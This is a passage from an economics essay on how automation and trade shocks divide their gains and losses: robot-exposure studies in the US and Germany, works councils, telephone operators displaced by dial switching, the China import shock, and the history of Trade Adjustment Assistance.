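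The decline of unions does not fit that timing well, because their share of the workforce had already been falling for 45 years by 2000. It better explains why the median fell behind the mean, which accounts for most of the gap between productivity and median compensation. Mishel and Bivens estimate that the decline of unions lowered the median wage by about 8% between 1979 and 2017. After 2000, however, labour's falling share explains 48% of the gap, slightly more than unequal pay does.

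Trade better fits the timing of the fall in labor's share of income, because imports from China grew rapidly after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Industries that employ many workers per dollar of sales shrank relative to others, which lowered labor's share nationally. Trade is a weaker explanation for a fall in labor's share within industries that face little foreign competition.

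Task models predict that automation could cause this kind of fall in labour's share, but the usual indicators of automation did not accelerate after 2000. Mishel and Bivens note that the pay advantage of college graduates grew about 70% more slowly between 2000 and 2017 than in the previous two decades, and that middle-skilled jobs stopped losing ground to high-skilled ones around 1999. They conclude that automation had no effect on wage inequality after 1995. That conclusion is too strong, because their indicators track which workers gain relative to others. A machine that replaced graduates and non-graduates alike could cut labour's share without changing either indicator. Studies of industrial robots provide a better test because they compare places and industries directly.

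Karabarbounis also considers rising markups of prices over costs and the concentration of sales in fewer firms. Both are consistent with labour's falling share, but they can have opposite effects on households. If a company grows because it is efficient, it may need few workers per dollar of sales and still lower its prices, so customers gain part of what workers lose. If it grows because rivals have disappeared, it can raise prices, and households lose both as workers and as customers.

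Employers' power to set wages may have the same effect as a markup. Mishel and Bivens cite estimates that employers pay 20% to 50% less than workers' output is worth. EPI's *What labor market changes have generated inequality and wage suppression?* argues that this power is large but has been roughly constant, and that workers' ability to resist it has declined. If so, breaking up dominant employers would not be enough to restore the old division of income.

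Evidence from other countries counts against explanations based only on technology or only on American conditions. Karabarbounis documents falling labour shares abroad, which American labour law can't explain. Technology also reached Canada and Britain, but research cited by Greenspon and colleagues finds that labour's share of Canada's net output fell very little between 1961 and 2019. A companion article in the same journal finds that productivity and median wages diverged much less in Britain than others have found in America.

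Mishel and Bivens offer the most complete accounting of the gap between productivity and median compensation. They attribute 55% of it to excessive unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and globalisation, and another 20% to practices such as contracts that forbid workers to join a competitor. Their total adds separate estimates, which assumes that the causes do not overlap. Their estimate of the effect of unemployment is also very sensitive to the benchmark rate. They calculate that the median wage in 2017 would have been 10% higher if unemployment had averaged 5.5% between 1979 and 2017, and 18% higher if it had averaged 5%.

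### Lower prices as a route to the household

Workers can also gain from technology as customers. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American nonfarm businesses have kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since World War II. This share counts only profit beyond the normal return on their investment. Innovators start with about 7% of the gain, but their share shrinks as rivals copy or replace the idea. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators keep a tiny fraction.

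He used the figure to question the stock-market boom of the late 1990s. In his example, the "new economy" makes up 5% of output, and its productivity growth jumps from 5% to 15% a year. The jump initially creates about $75 billion in value. If the new companies could keep 90% of such gains, their stock would be worth about $6 trillion more, close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. Investors were pricing in about forty times the portion of gains that innovators had historically kept.

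Not all of the other 98% reaches the median worker. Buyers of innovations include other businesses, foreigners and rich households, and a household benefits in proportion to what it buys. Official consumer price indexes have risen much faster for some purchases than for others. Between the early 1980s and 2019, overall prices rose to roughly two and a half times their starting level. New car prices rose by about half and clothing prices by about a quarter, but housing costs more than tripled, medical care prices rose about fivefold and college tuition about eightfold.

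A household that spends 5% of its budget on electronics saves 2.5% of its budget when electronics prices halve. If it spends a third of its budget on rent, a 7.5% rise in rent relative to its income cancels that saving.

Nordhaus estimated who gains from an innovation, not where innovations occur, so these price rises don't contradict his findings. Teaching and nursing have changed less than manufacturing, but schools and hospitals must match the pay their staff could earn elsewhere, so the relative prices of education and health care rise as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. Part of workers' compensation also goes to health insurance instead of wages. Total compensation grew from 1.05 to 1.16 times wages between 1961 and 2019, according to Greenspon and colleagues, and some of that increase paid for more expensive care.

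Real wages are already adjusted for consumer prices, so adding the gains from cheap televisions to the 16% rise in median compensation would count them twice. Consumer prices rose faster than output prices, which slowed real pay growth, but mostly before 2000. Mishel and Bivens find that this gap reduced growth by 0.24 percentage points a year from 1979 to 1995 and by only 0.07 from 2000 to 2019.

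Housing is the hardest case for passing on productivity gains through lower prices, because land in successful cities is scarce and local rules limit building. When productivity raises incomes there, people bid more for the same homes. Homeowners who stay lose little, and those who sell and move away gain. Tenants can lose much of a raise, and of what they save on cheaper household devices, to higher rent.

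## Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots are easier to study than automation in general, because carmakers bought them in large numbers and most other industries bought few. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that surveys robot suppliers, counts a machine as an industrial robot if it runs automatically, can do several jobs and can be reprogrammed. This definition includes welding and painting arms but excludes looms, lifts and office software.

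Germany has used robots much more heavily than the United States. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) reports that Germany had 7.6 robots per thousand workers in 2014, against 1.6 in the United States. About a quarter of German employment was still in manufacturing, against less than 9% of American employment. If robots only replaced workers, Germany should have lost more jobs. German workers also have more say over dismissals and changes at work, so comparing the two countries is a rough test of whether institutions affect who gains and who loses from the same technology.

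### Comparing places by their industries

The trade body's data give robots by country and industry, not by town. Economists therefore predict how many robots each area received from the industries it had at the start:

**exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of the area's jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry nationally)**

Suppose carmakers add 100 robots per thousand workers and food firms add 5. An area with 20% of its jobs in cars and 10% in food has an exposure of 20.5 robots per thousand workers. An area with 1% in cars and 29% in food has an exposure of about 2.5. Researchers then test whether jobs and pay changed differently in the two areas over the following years.

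Firms may buy robots because demand for their products is growing or because they are under some other pressure. To isolate the purchases that came from better robots, the American and German studies use robot adoption in other rich countries to predict adoption at home. This method fails if another shock, such as cheap imports, hit the same industries across countries, so both studies also adjust for trade.

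The method measures how exposed areas fared relative to other areas, not the national effect. If robots make cars 5% cheaper, buyers in every area gain, and the comparison misses that gain. To estimate the national effect, economists have to add a model of trade between areas, with assumptions about how much robots cut costs and how readily buyers switch between products.

### The American estimates

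In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. According to MIT Sloan, the share of people with a job fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in a zone with average exposure to robots, compared with a zone with no exposure. Before 1990, the most exposed zones had been on a similar path to the others.

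With trade between areas included, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* (2020) reports this as 3.3 jobs lost nationally for each robot, compared with 6.6 locally. The national loss is smaller because cheaper goods and other benefits reach the rest of the country.

The local estimate is more reliable than the national one. In a 2017 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional robot eliminated 6.2 jobs locally and, on their preferred assumptions, 5.6 nationally. In the published version, the local estimate was almost the same, but the national one was two fifths lower.

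The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so 0.42% is roughly the total effect on the average wage over that period. Productivity growth of 2% a year would make up that loss in two and a half months. The losses were much larger in some places and jobs. They were largest in Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, all in Michigan, and fell mainly on factory workers without a college degree. The 2017 draft found no occupation or education group in which employment rose to compensate. In these areas the displacement effect was larger than the productivity effect.

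### The German estimates

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues applied the same method to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. The table compares the local estimates for one more robot per thousand workers.

| | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots added per thousand workers | about 1 | 4.6 |
| Change in the employment rate (percentage points) | −0.39 | +0.01 |
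| Jobs gained or lost per robot | −6.6 | +0.3 |
| Change in the average wage | −0.77% | −0.04% |

The three German effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but there was a large shift in jobs between sectors. Each robot eliminated 1.7 factory jobs and added 2.0 jobs elsewhere, mostly in firms that sell services such as IT, cleaning and security to other businesses. In an earlier draft, *German Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017) estimated the total loss at about 275,000 factory jobs, or 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over those twenty years.

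The shift from factory to service jobs is less certain than the lack of an overall effect on employment. Areas with similar industries tend to be affected by the same economic changes, and when Dauth and colleagues account for this, neither the factory losses nor the service gains are statistically significant. The service gains also came almost entirely from areas exposed to robots in the car industry. Some of these gains may be existing jobs that moved to a new employer, since a factory's cleaning jobs count as service jobs once it hires an outside firm to do the work.

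#### Who bore the cost

Over twenty years, a German factory worker in one of the industries most exposed to robots (the 90th percentile) spent about 890 more days at the original plant than a similar worker in one of the least exposed (the 10th percentile). Much of the extra time was in a different occupation, generally one that paid more and involved less routine work.

The burden fell on people who had not yet been hired. More than half of the lost factory jobs would otherwise have gone to young people entering work. In exposed areas, more young people went to university, fewer took apprenticeships, and many started in services instead. Dauth and colleagues think this could have left them better off in the long run. Similarly, on the American docks, registered men kept their pay while the next generation found fewer openings.

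The findings on pay changed between versions. The 2018 draft found that wages over the twenty years were about 5% lower for the most exposed workers than for the least exposed, and suggested workers had accepted lower pay in return for security. In the 2021 version, the average loss of earnings is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That average combines gains for workers who stayed at their plant with losses for those who had to leave. Machine operators did worst. Those in industries at the 75th percentile of exposure lost a total of about 41% of one year's earnings over the two decades, relative to those at the 25th percentile.

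#### Labour's share still fell

Staying employed did not give workers the productivity gains. The 2018 draft compared counties at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to robots between 2004 and 2014. Output per worker grew 1.75% more in the more exposed county, and labour's share of local output fell 1.32 percentage points more.

If labour's share of output began at 60%, a fall of 1.32 points reduces it by 2.2%. Multiplying 1.0175 by 0.978 gives 0.995, so pay per worker ended up about 0.5% lower in the exposed county although each worker produced more, and owners received all of the extra output. That fits the 2017 draft, which found that robots raised productivity but not wages.

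This is the most direct evidence on how robots changed the division of income in Germany, but it covers only ten years, the data are missing for 30 of the 402 counties, and the 2021 version leaves the estimate out. It also compares counties, so it misses any gain that German households received through cheaper cars.

### Did German institutions make the difference?

Dauth and colleagues divided Germany into areas where union membership was above and below the median in 1993. One more robot per thousand workers cut factory employment by 0.26% in the more unionised areas and by 0.75% in the less unionised areas. Workers in the more unionised areas were also twice as likely to be kept on because of robots. But both job-loss estimates are imprecise, and the more unionised areas may have differed in other ways.

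The effect of robots on jobs also seems to have depended on how unions bargained. In the 2018 draft, robots reduced employment most in industries where one agreement set wages for every firm, and least where firms could negotiate their own agreements. Employers may have been willing to keep people on only if they could adjust pay.

German workers in any plant with at least five permanent employees may elect a works council, and in 2015 about 41% of workers had one. A council can object to a dismissal, and only a labour court can overrule it. It also shares decisions with the employer on working hours and monitoring. It can't bargain over wages, though it can influence which pay grade a worker is put in.

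Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed workers in plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker with a similar one in the same industry and occupation whose plant had not adopted robots, separately for plants with and without a works council. Robots made production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay in plants with a council, but had no such effect in plants without one. Older workers gained most, because they found it hardest to get another job.

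Councils also protected the pay of the workers most at risk. *Technologisation*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, reports that robots lowered the wages of production workers in easily automated jobs by about 3.5%, but that councils prevented such losses. This protection seems to have come partly at the expense of staff outside production, since Findeisen and colleagues found that councils also limited their gains.

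Despite this protection, plants with works councils bought no fewer robots than other plants. The robots they bought were better, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of workers in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher than in other plants, and the gap widened to about 15 points while robots were being installed. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a plant that can't easily dismiss people has little reason to buy a machine that saves only slightly more than it costs, known in task models as "so-so" automation.

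This evidence has two limits. Workers choose whether to elect a council, and large plants have one far more often than small ones, so some of the advantage may come from differences between the plants rather than from the councils. Where employers had trouble finding staff, plants without a council kept their workers as often as plants with one, so the labour shortage had the same effect as the law on councils.

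Germany also differs from the United States in ways that have little to do with labour law. It builds many of the robots it uses, and it sells cars worldwide, so cheaper production brings in more orders than it would in a smaller market. Comparing the two countries can't separate these advantages from the effect of unions and councils. Comparisons within Germany are more convincing. They suggest that institutions determined who lost a job and whose pay fell, but provide much less evidence that institutions raised labour's overall share.

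### Where robots raised output without cutting jobs

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimate that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5% over the period, and lowered prices. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of employment did. Robohub's summary of the research, *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, adds that wages rose and the labour share did not change significantly.

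These results are the best evidence that workers in general gained from robots, through both higher pay and lower prices. They are in tension with the falling labour share in German counties, but the studies cover different periods. The German estimate begins in 2004, and the 2017 draft found that robots had become somewhat worse for workers over time. The studies also use different units, and a comparison of industries does not track a worker who leaves a car plant and takes a lower-paid job in a shop.

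Japan, which adopted robots earlier than almost any other country, also seems to have gained jobs, according to research by Adachi and co-authors (2024) cited by Findeisen and colleagues. Employment may be more likely to grow alongside robot use in a country that exports much of what its robots make.

#### How a firm can hire while its industry shrinks

Studies of individual firms usually find that firms employ more people after they install robots. Findeisen and colleagues note that this growth often comes at the expense of competitors.

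In a hypothetical industry, ten firms each employ 100 people and make 100 units. One firm buys robots that halve the labour it needs per unit. It cuts its price, and its sales rise from 100 units to 250, which takes 125 workers. Total sales in the industry rise only from 1,000 units to 1,050, so the other nine firms' sales fall from 900 to 800, and they need 800 workers. The firm with robots has added 25 jobs and its rivals have cut 100, so the industry has lost 75.

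A researcher who compared the firm with its rivals would see a 25% rise against an 11% fall and might conclude that robots create jobs. Firms that buy robots also tend to be larger and more productive beforehand, which biases the comparison further in their favor.

The effect on jobs depends on where the extra sales come from. If the rivals had kept all their customers, the industry would have gained 25 jobs. An exporting country can take sales from foreign firms, and then the new jobs appear in its own statistics and the losses in another country's. This may partly explain why job outcomes look better in Germany and Japan than in the United States, though none of these studies tests it.

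### Automation and American wage inequality

Robots are only one kind of automation, and a 0.42% fall in the average wage can't explain much of the rise in American inequality. In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo published a broader estimate that also covers specialised machinery and software. They sorted workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. For each group they calculated how many of its tasks machines had taken over, based on how far labour's share had fallen in the industries where the group did routine work. Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth. They concluded that these task losses account for 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016.

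The figure describes differences between groups, such as graduates and people who left school at 18. It leaves out inequality among people of the same age, sex and education, which accounts for much of the overall rise. This matters for Germany, for example, where Dauth and colleagues found little difference in the effect of robots between workers with and without higher education. The gap opened between similar workers who managed to stay at their plant and those who did not.

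A second objection is that the study detects automation through falls in labour's share of an industry's income, which can have other causes. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for market power and the decline of unions, and the relationship held. They also repeated the analysis using only the part of the fall that followed spending on automation. These checks answer much of the objection, but they can't fully separate causes that arrived together, such as a new machine in a plant whose union had just lost its power to bargain over it.

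Mishel and Bivens noted that growth in graduates' pay advantage slowed after 2000, which is harder to explain. The comparison between groups, like the comparison between areas, measures only relative changes in pay. A group can fall behind others while its real wage rises, so we can tell little from the estimate alone about how much richer or poorer automation made the median worker.

### Robots and votes

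Losses concentrated in a few places can have political effects even if the national average loss is small. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump increased the Republican share of the vote more in areas where exposure to robots had grown more just before the 2016 presidential election, even after allowing for trade and offshoring. They calculated that if exposure had not risen in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and become president.

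The relationship between robots and votes is more informative than the claim about the result, because Trump won those three states by a total of about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million, and almost anything that moved a few voters could have decided them. The study also uses data on areas, not individual voters. An area that lost factory jobs may have swung because of its shopkeepers and pensioners, while the displaced workers did not vote.

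Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig addressed this second problem by studying individual voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used traits such as age and education to predict which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because someone displaced by a robot may now drive a van. To measure each person's exposure, they combined these predictions with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right.

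The result held after adjustment for attitudes to immigration, cultural conservatism and globalisation. But each person's exposure was predicted from their background, so it may also capture other reasons why people with that background vote as they do. Import competition also shifted votes, often in the same industrial regions. Neither study surveyed voters on what they wanted done about robots, and support for a radical-right party could reflect a wish for protection from machines, imports or immigration.

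## Who paid for change: telephone operators and factory towns

Robots lowered the average American wage by less than half a percent, but factory workers in Detroit and Lansing lost much more. Such a change can still meet the compensation principle if the winners could repay the losers and still gain. The British economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed this idea in 1939, using free trade as his example. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, explains that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and pay those who lost income, so that nobody ended up worse off. Kaldor's test did not require the payment. He thought that whether to pay was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

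Suppose a cheaper way of making something saves 95 people $100 a year each and costs five people $1,000 a year each. The gains total $9,500 and the losses $5,000, so the change passes a cost-benefit test. A yearly tax of about $53 on each winner would repay the losers and leave each winner about $47 better off. Without the tax, five people are $1,000 a year poorer, even though both the average and the median person gain.

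Real taxes make the test harder to pass, because they discourage some of the activity they fall on. In their study of imports from China, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) use a typical estimate that each dollar of tax costs the economy another 40 cents. Repaying $5,000 would then cost the winners $7,000, which they could still afford. If the five losers had lost $1,400 each, repaying them would cost $9,800, more than the winners gained.

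Transition costs are the earnings, jobs and local revenue that people lose while an economy adjusts. Researchers have to follow the same people for years to measure these losses, because a town can regain as many jobs as it lost without the new jobs going to the people who lost the old ones.

### The end of the switchboard

In 1920 most American telephone calls went through an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almost all operators were young, white, American-born women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, had so many of them that it was the country's largest employer. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so about one in seven white American women born around 1900 probably did the job at some point.

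Around 1920, AT&T began installing dial telephones and machinery that connected local calls automatically. By 1940, 60% of its telephones had a dial. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover itself took minutes, so a small city lost most of its operator jobs at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these changeovers from AT&T's archives and some 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that changed over by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not.

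Following the operators themselves was harder, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, using family trees that amateur genealogists had built online. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

The number of young operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% after the changeover. Ten years later, women who had held the job beforehand were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would have been without the changeover, a fall of about a third. Those over 25 were 7 points less likely to be working at all. Younger operators lost less, partly because many of them would have left work within ten years anyway. Among the women who still worked, about 10% more had moved to a lower-paying occupation,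 and their occupations paid around 5% less on average. This measure uses the typical pay of an occupation, so it doesn't count the loss to a woman who started at the bottom of a new one.

According to a 1933 US Department of Labor report, 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities had jobs a year later, 18 of them back at the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

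Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 points, but the share who worked at all did not change. The estimate for overall employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely but not impossible. Among young women with jobs, the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, who earned about as much as operators. Teenagers more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of teenagers' occupations fell by about 2%.

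#### Why employment held up

Telephone operators lost their jobs to the dial, but customers did not get the lower prices through which automation can create jobs elsewhere in task models. Telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced the dial, and told regulators that they needed the money to pay for the equipment. Dialling also saved businesses little time, less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

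Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that would-be operators had pushed other people out of secretarial work, or that electricity and motor vehicles had arrived in the same cities at the same time. That left new tasks as the most likely explanation. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when a doctor hired a stenographer to take notes on patients.

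This evidence is indirect, since it rests partly on ruling out the alternatives. The wage data are too imprecise to exclude a 10% fall in young women's pay. New work also did not appear everywhere. Young women's employment fell after the changeover in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, and in those that the Great Depression hit hardest. Offices across the country were hiring many more women in these decades, which gave new entrants other jobs to take.

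AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, so until then Black women had no such jobs to lose. Unlike the handloom weavers, who kept working for less and less, operators could not compete with the machine by accepting lower pay. Established workers suffered most of the losses, whereas much of the concern about generative AI is for young people entering exposed jobs.

### What a lost job costs

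Losing a long-held job reduces earnings for many years. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s after at least six years with an employer that then shrank sharply. Their earnings began to slip before they left, dropped steeply when they did, and settled about 25% below what they would otherwise have earned. Even those who found work at a similar firm had large losses.

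Most of displaced workers' lost earnings come from lower pay in their new jobs rather than from time out of work, according to the Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*. Unemployment insurance stops when someone finds a job, so it doesn't make up for the lower pay.

Steven Davis and Till von Wachter extended the evidence in 2011 with Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They added up men's earnings losses over the twenty years after a mass layoff, discounting later years at 5% a year. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years.

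A man who had earned $50,000 a year would lose $70,000 in good times and $140,000 in bad ones. Unemployment benefit at half pay for 26 weeks would give him $12,500, or 18% of the smaller loss and 9% of the larger one. Both studies cover people with several years in the job, and workers with short tenure usually lose less. But the difference between good and bad times suggests that the same technology can do twice as much harm if it arrives in a slump.

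### Imports from China

The best-measured recent shock to American factory towns came from trade, not technology. China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015, rising faster after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate that the shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline. Imports often closed whole plants, while a firm that buys robots usually stays open and keeps some of its workers. The trade shock is therefore better evidence of how workers and towns recover from a large loss of jobs than of how many jobs a machine will eliminate.

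Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports by the method Acemoglu and Restrepo later used for robots, with China's exports to other rich countries as the outside predictor. Their 2013 study covers 722 local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. Three-quarters of the fall came from people leaving the labour force, and the rest from people who were out of work but looking for it. The fall was 1.11 points for people who had not been to college and 0.42 for those who had.

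Weekly pay outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8%, because former factory workers competed for jobs in shops and on building sites while local people had less to spend. Average pay inside manufacturing did not fall, possibly because the most productive workers kept their jobs. Income from wages and salaries fell by an average of about $549 a year per working-age adult in the area, including those who had never worked in a factory.

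#### The losses lasted

Economists had expected people to move or change industry until the losses were spread thinly across the country. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) looked for a recovery in the almost ten years after China's share of the American market stopped rising, around 2010. They found that by 2019 import competition had lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the actual decline. Other jobs offset little of this loss, 86% of which showed up as a lower overall employment rate.

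Two places in North Carolina show why averages can mislead. Hickory, a furniture town, and Raleigh both faced some of the country's sharpest increases in import competition. In 2000, 43% of working-age people in Hickory had a factory job and 16% had a degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh. Across the country, the lasting falls in employment came in areas like Hickory, with few graduates. In areas with more graduates, some people moved away, and the effect on income per head had almost disappeared by 2016. Import competition also lowered house prices and property tax revenue, which left towns with less money for schools and roads just as more residents needed help.

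#### Could the winners have paid?

Like the robot estimates, these estimates compare areas with one another, so they leave out the benefit of cheaper goods, which reached every area. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimated in 2019 that lower prices from trade with China were worth about $400,000 to American consumers for each job the trade displaced. At that rate, the winners could have fully compensated a worker who lost $70,000, or even $140,000, and kept most of the gain.

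The estimate is at the high end. Pay also fell outside manufacturing, so displaced workers were not the only losers. Autor and colleagues accept that the country as a whole gained from trade with China, which therefore probably passed the compensation test nationally. But they calculate that even if prices fell as much as the high estimates imply, a substantial number of local areas still ended up with lower average real incomes.

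### Places recovered, but most of their workers did not

Later research complicates the picture of permanent decline. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used government earnings records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure to Chinese imports, a large but not extreme difference between areas. The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

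| Change by 2019 in a more exposed area | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +3.5 |
| All jobs | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age population with a job | about −1 |

Exposed areas ended up with more jobs but a lower employment rate, because their populations grew. A town that starts with 1,000 adults and 700 jobs and ends with 1,100 adults and 750 jobs has gained 50 jobs, but its employment rate has fallen from 70% to 68%. Accounting for population growth also reduces the conflict with the 2021 study, which measured jobs against the current population and found no recovery.

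All the job growth came after 2010, and most of it went to new workers. Many had been children in 2000, and others were immigrants taking their first American job. Women, graduates and American-born Hispanic workers were over-represented. The new jobs were mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and about two thirds of the growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Cheap rents and empty commercial buildings may have attracted employers, and retired residents with Social Security and Medicare needed care.

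People who worked in the factories in 2000 became less likely to move to another area than similar workers elsewhere. Falling house prices made it harder to sell their homes, and many had family nearby. Few found work outside manufacturing, and most of those still in it stayed until retirement with slower pay growth. Their employment rate was about 1 percentage point lower by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019. By then the best-paid third had nearly caught up, but workers who had started in the lower and middle thirds of earnings were still less likely to have reached the top third.

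In exposed areas, 56% of the decline in factory jobs came from young people no longer entering them, a pattern also seen in the German counties that installed robots. For both telephone operators and factory workers, local employment eventually held up or recovered, but the workers who had been there first did worse. Many young women who would have become operators became secretaries at similar pay, while most of the jobs that replaced factory work paid less.

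### How much the government replaced

Tax-funded programmes paid some of the losers without anyone deciding to compensate them for trade. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2013 how much each kind of payment rose for every $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker:

| Type of payment | Rise per resident per year |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement | $10.00 |
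| Social Security disability | $8.40 |
| Income support, including food stamps | $7.20 |
| Education and training | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All payments, including others | $57.73 |

These amounts are per resident, including children and pensioners, while the $549 loss is per working-age adult. About two thirds of residents are of working age, so the payments come to roughly $90 per working-age adult, or a sixth of the lost wages. Hanson gave a similar figure, about 15% of lost income, in a GPB report. Some of the estimates in the table, including the largest, are imprecise, and Medicare payments for hospital bills do not replace wages.

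The biggest cash payments went to people who had stopped working. About one in ten of those who lost work because of imports began to receive disability benefits, which go only to people who can show they are unable to hold a job. The system therefore paid former factory workers more readily to leave work than to find a new job.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created specifically for these workers, provided the smallest amount in the table. David McDonald, the steelworkers' leader, had proposed something similar to a presidential commission in 1954, but the commission rejected it by 16 votes to 1. Congress adopted Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to win unions' support for President Kennedy's tariff cuts, according to *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984).

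Trade Adjustment Assistance was generous on paper. Together with unemployment insurance, it could pay up to 75% of a worker's old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks during free training. It also helped with moving costs. But workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the main cause of their job loss, and the government approved none of the 26 applications in the first six years.

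Congress relaxed the eligibility rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to under 15% a year later. In 2009 Congress made service workers eligible and extended payments to up to two and a half years for people in training. Workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could claim up to $10,000 of the difference, a loss that unemployment insurance does not cover. About 280,000 people qualified in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980, but by then China's export surge was nearly over. In 2007, the surge's last year of rapid growth before the recession, the programme had paid out about $2 per American.

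#### Did it work for those who got it?

Critics argued that the programme failed even the people it reached. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica and three earlier ones that found no improvement in participants' employment. These evaluations compared participants with other unemployed workers who looked similar. The comparison is weak if applicants had worse prospects to begin with, and a short follow-up captures the earnings lost during training but not any later gains.

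Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used a better comparison. The Department of Labor assigned applications to investigators more or less by chance, and some investigators approved far more cases than others. Similar groups of laid-off workers could therefore get different decisions for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Over the next ten years, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who were turned down, through both higher pay and more time in work. The annual gain had disappeared by the end of the decade.

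The estimate covers borderline applications, where the outcome depended on the investigator, so workers with clear-cut cases may have gained more or less. Still, $50,000 is a large part of the $70,000 loss that Davis and von Wachter's figures imply for a man earning $50,000 a year who lost his job in good times. Too few workers got the help, and that seems to have been a bigger problem than its quality, as Leibenluft also concludes.

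The programme stopped accepting new workers in 2022, when Congress failed to renew its authority to do so. By March 2026 it served only people it had already approved, and the second Trump administration had proposed closing it. The Century Foundation had suggested widening it to cover jobs lost to technology, with a government list of affected occupations so that workers would not each have to prove why they lost their jobs. Telephone operators would have been easy to list in 1930, but a list would be harder to write for AI, which may take over part of the work in many occupations at once.

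### Why the losers seldom collect

The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance suggests that the losers from a change have most power before it happens, when its supporters still need their consent. Congress created or enlarged the programme in 1962, 1974 and 2002 as part of bargains over trade powers. Once a trade deal is in force, its supporters no longer need the losers' consent, and the payments have to compete with the rest of the budget. The 2009 expansion was an exception, passed in a stimulus law during a deep recession. West Coast dockers, by contrast, got their money in the same contract that allowed the machines, and could stop work if employers broke it.

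Compensation is also hard to win votes for, because the winners who would be taxed outnumber the losers who would benefit. In the example of 95 winners and five losers, a tax of $53 takes half of each winner's gain. An official can also shrink a programme without a vote in Congress, as the approval rate of the early 1980s showed. Programmes with general rules held up better. Disability insurance was open to anyone who met its conditions, and its extra payments to exposed areas were about 37 times those from the scheme that Congress had designed for them. This favours broad social insurance, though disability insurance has the drawback of requiring people to give up work.

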